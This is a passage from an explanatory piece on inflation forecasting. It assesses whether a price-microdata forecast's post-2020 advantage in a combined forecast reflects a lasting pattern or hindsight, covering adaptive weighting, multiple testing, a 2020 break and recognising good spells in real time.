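A central bank using such a forecast would have to rely on it only when it works. The study combines the microdata forecast, the seasonal ARIMA forecast and a machine-learning forecast from 36 economic series. The combination gives more weight to the forecasts that have recently been more accurate, using only errors already known at each date. On average, it was 1.2 percent less accurate than the seasonal ARIMA before 2020 and 16 percent more accurate afterwards. Microdata contributed only a small part of that gain. Leaving them out raised the average error after 2020 by about 3 percent, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.001).

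The tests do not account for all of the study's searching. The study includes a forecast in the combination if it passes either the scan test or the full-sample test against each forecast already included. This gives a forecast two chances to pass each comparison, and doubling the p-value of 0.041 to allow for that gives 0.08. The study also tried other ways of summarizing the prices, and its preferred version did best after 2020. More importantly, the tests that admitted the microdata forecast used data up to 2024, while the combination's record starts in 2007. A forecaster in 2019 would have seen that the method had lost to the benchmark at every horizon and would have had little reason to include it.

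### Evidence or hindsight?

If an economist notices that a model forecast well in 2021–23 and then runs an ordinary test on those years, the test will tend to confirm the good performance, because that performance was the reason for choosing the years. The fluctuation and scan tests correct for this by repeating the search on artificial data or by using higher critical values. A rejection then means that the good spell probably wasn't just luck, but it doesn't mean that the spell will recur.

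A spell is better evidence of a lasting pattern if there was a reason to expect it before anyone looked at the forecast errors. The microdata study had such a reason, because in some models of how firms set prices, individual prices help to predict inflation only after large shocks, when many firms change their prices at once. The study also based its dividing line at 2020 on the behaviour of inflation, not on when the errors changed.

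It also helps if the pattern appears in another period. Barnichon and Shapiro could check their vacancy measures against the high inflation of the late 1970s, but the British price data begin in 1996 and contain only one surge.

Forecasters also need to recognize a model's good spell while it is happening. At the twelve-month horizon, the weight on the microdata forecast peaked in 2023, after inflation had started to fall, because the error of a twelve-month forecast is known only a year later. Stock and Watson's disappointing switching rule had the same problem. The adaptive combination did better, but almost all of its advantage over the benchmark comes from one episode.
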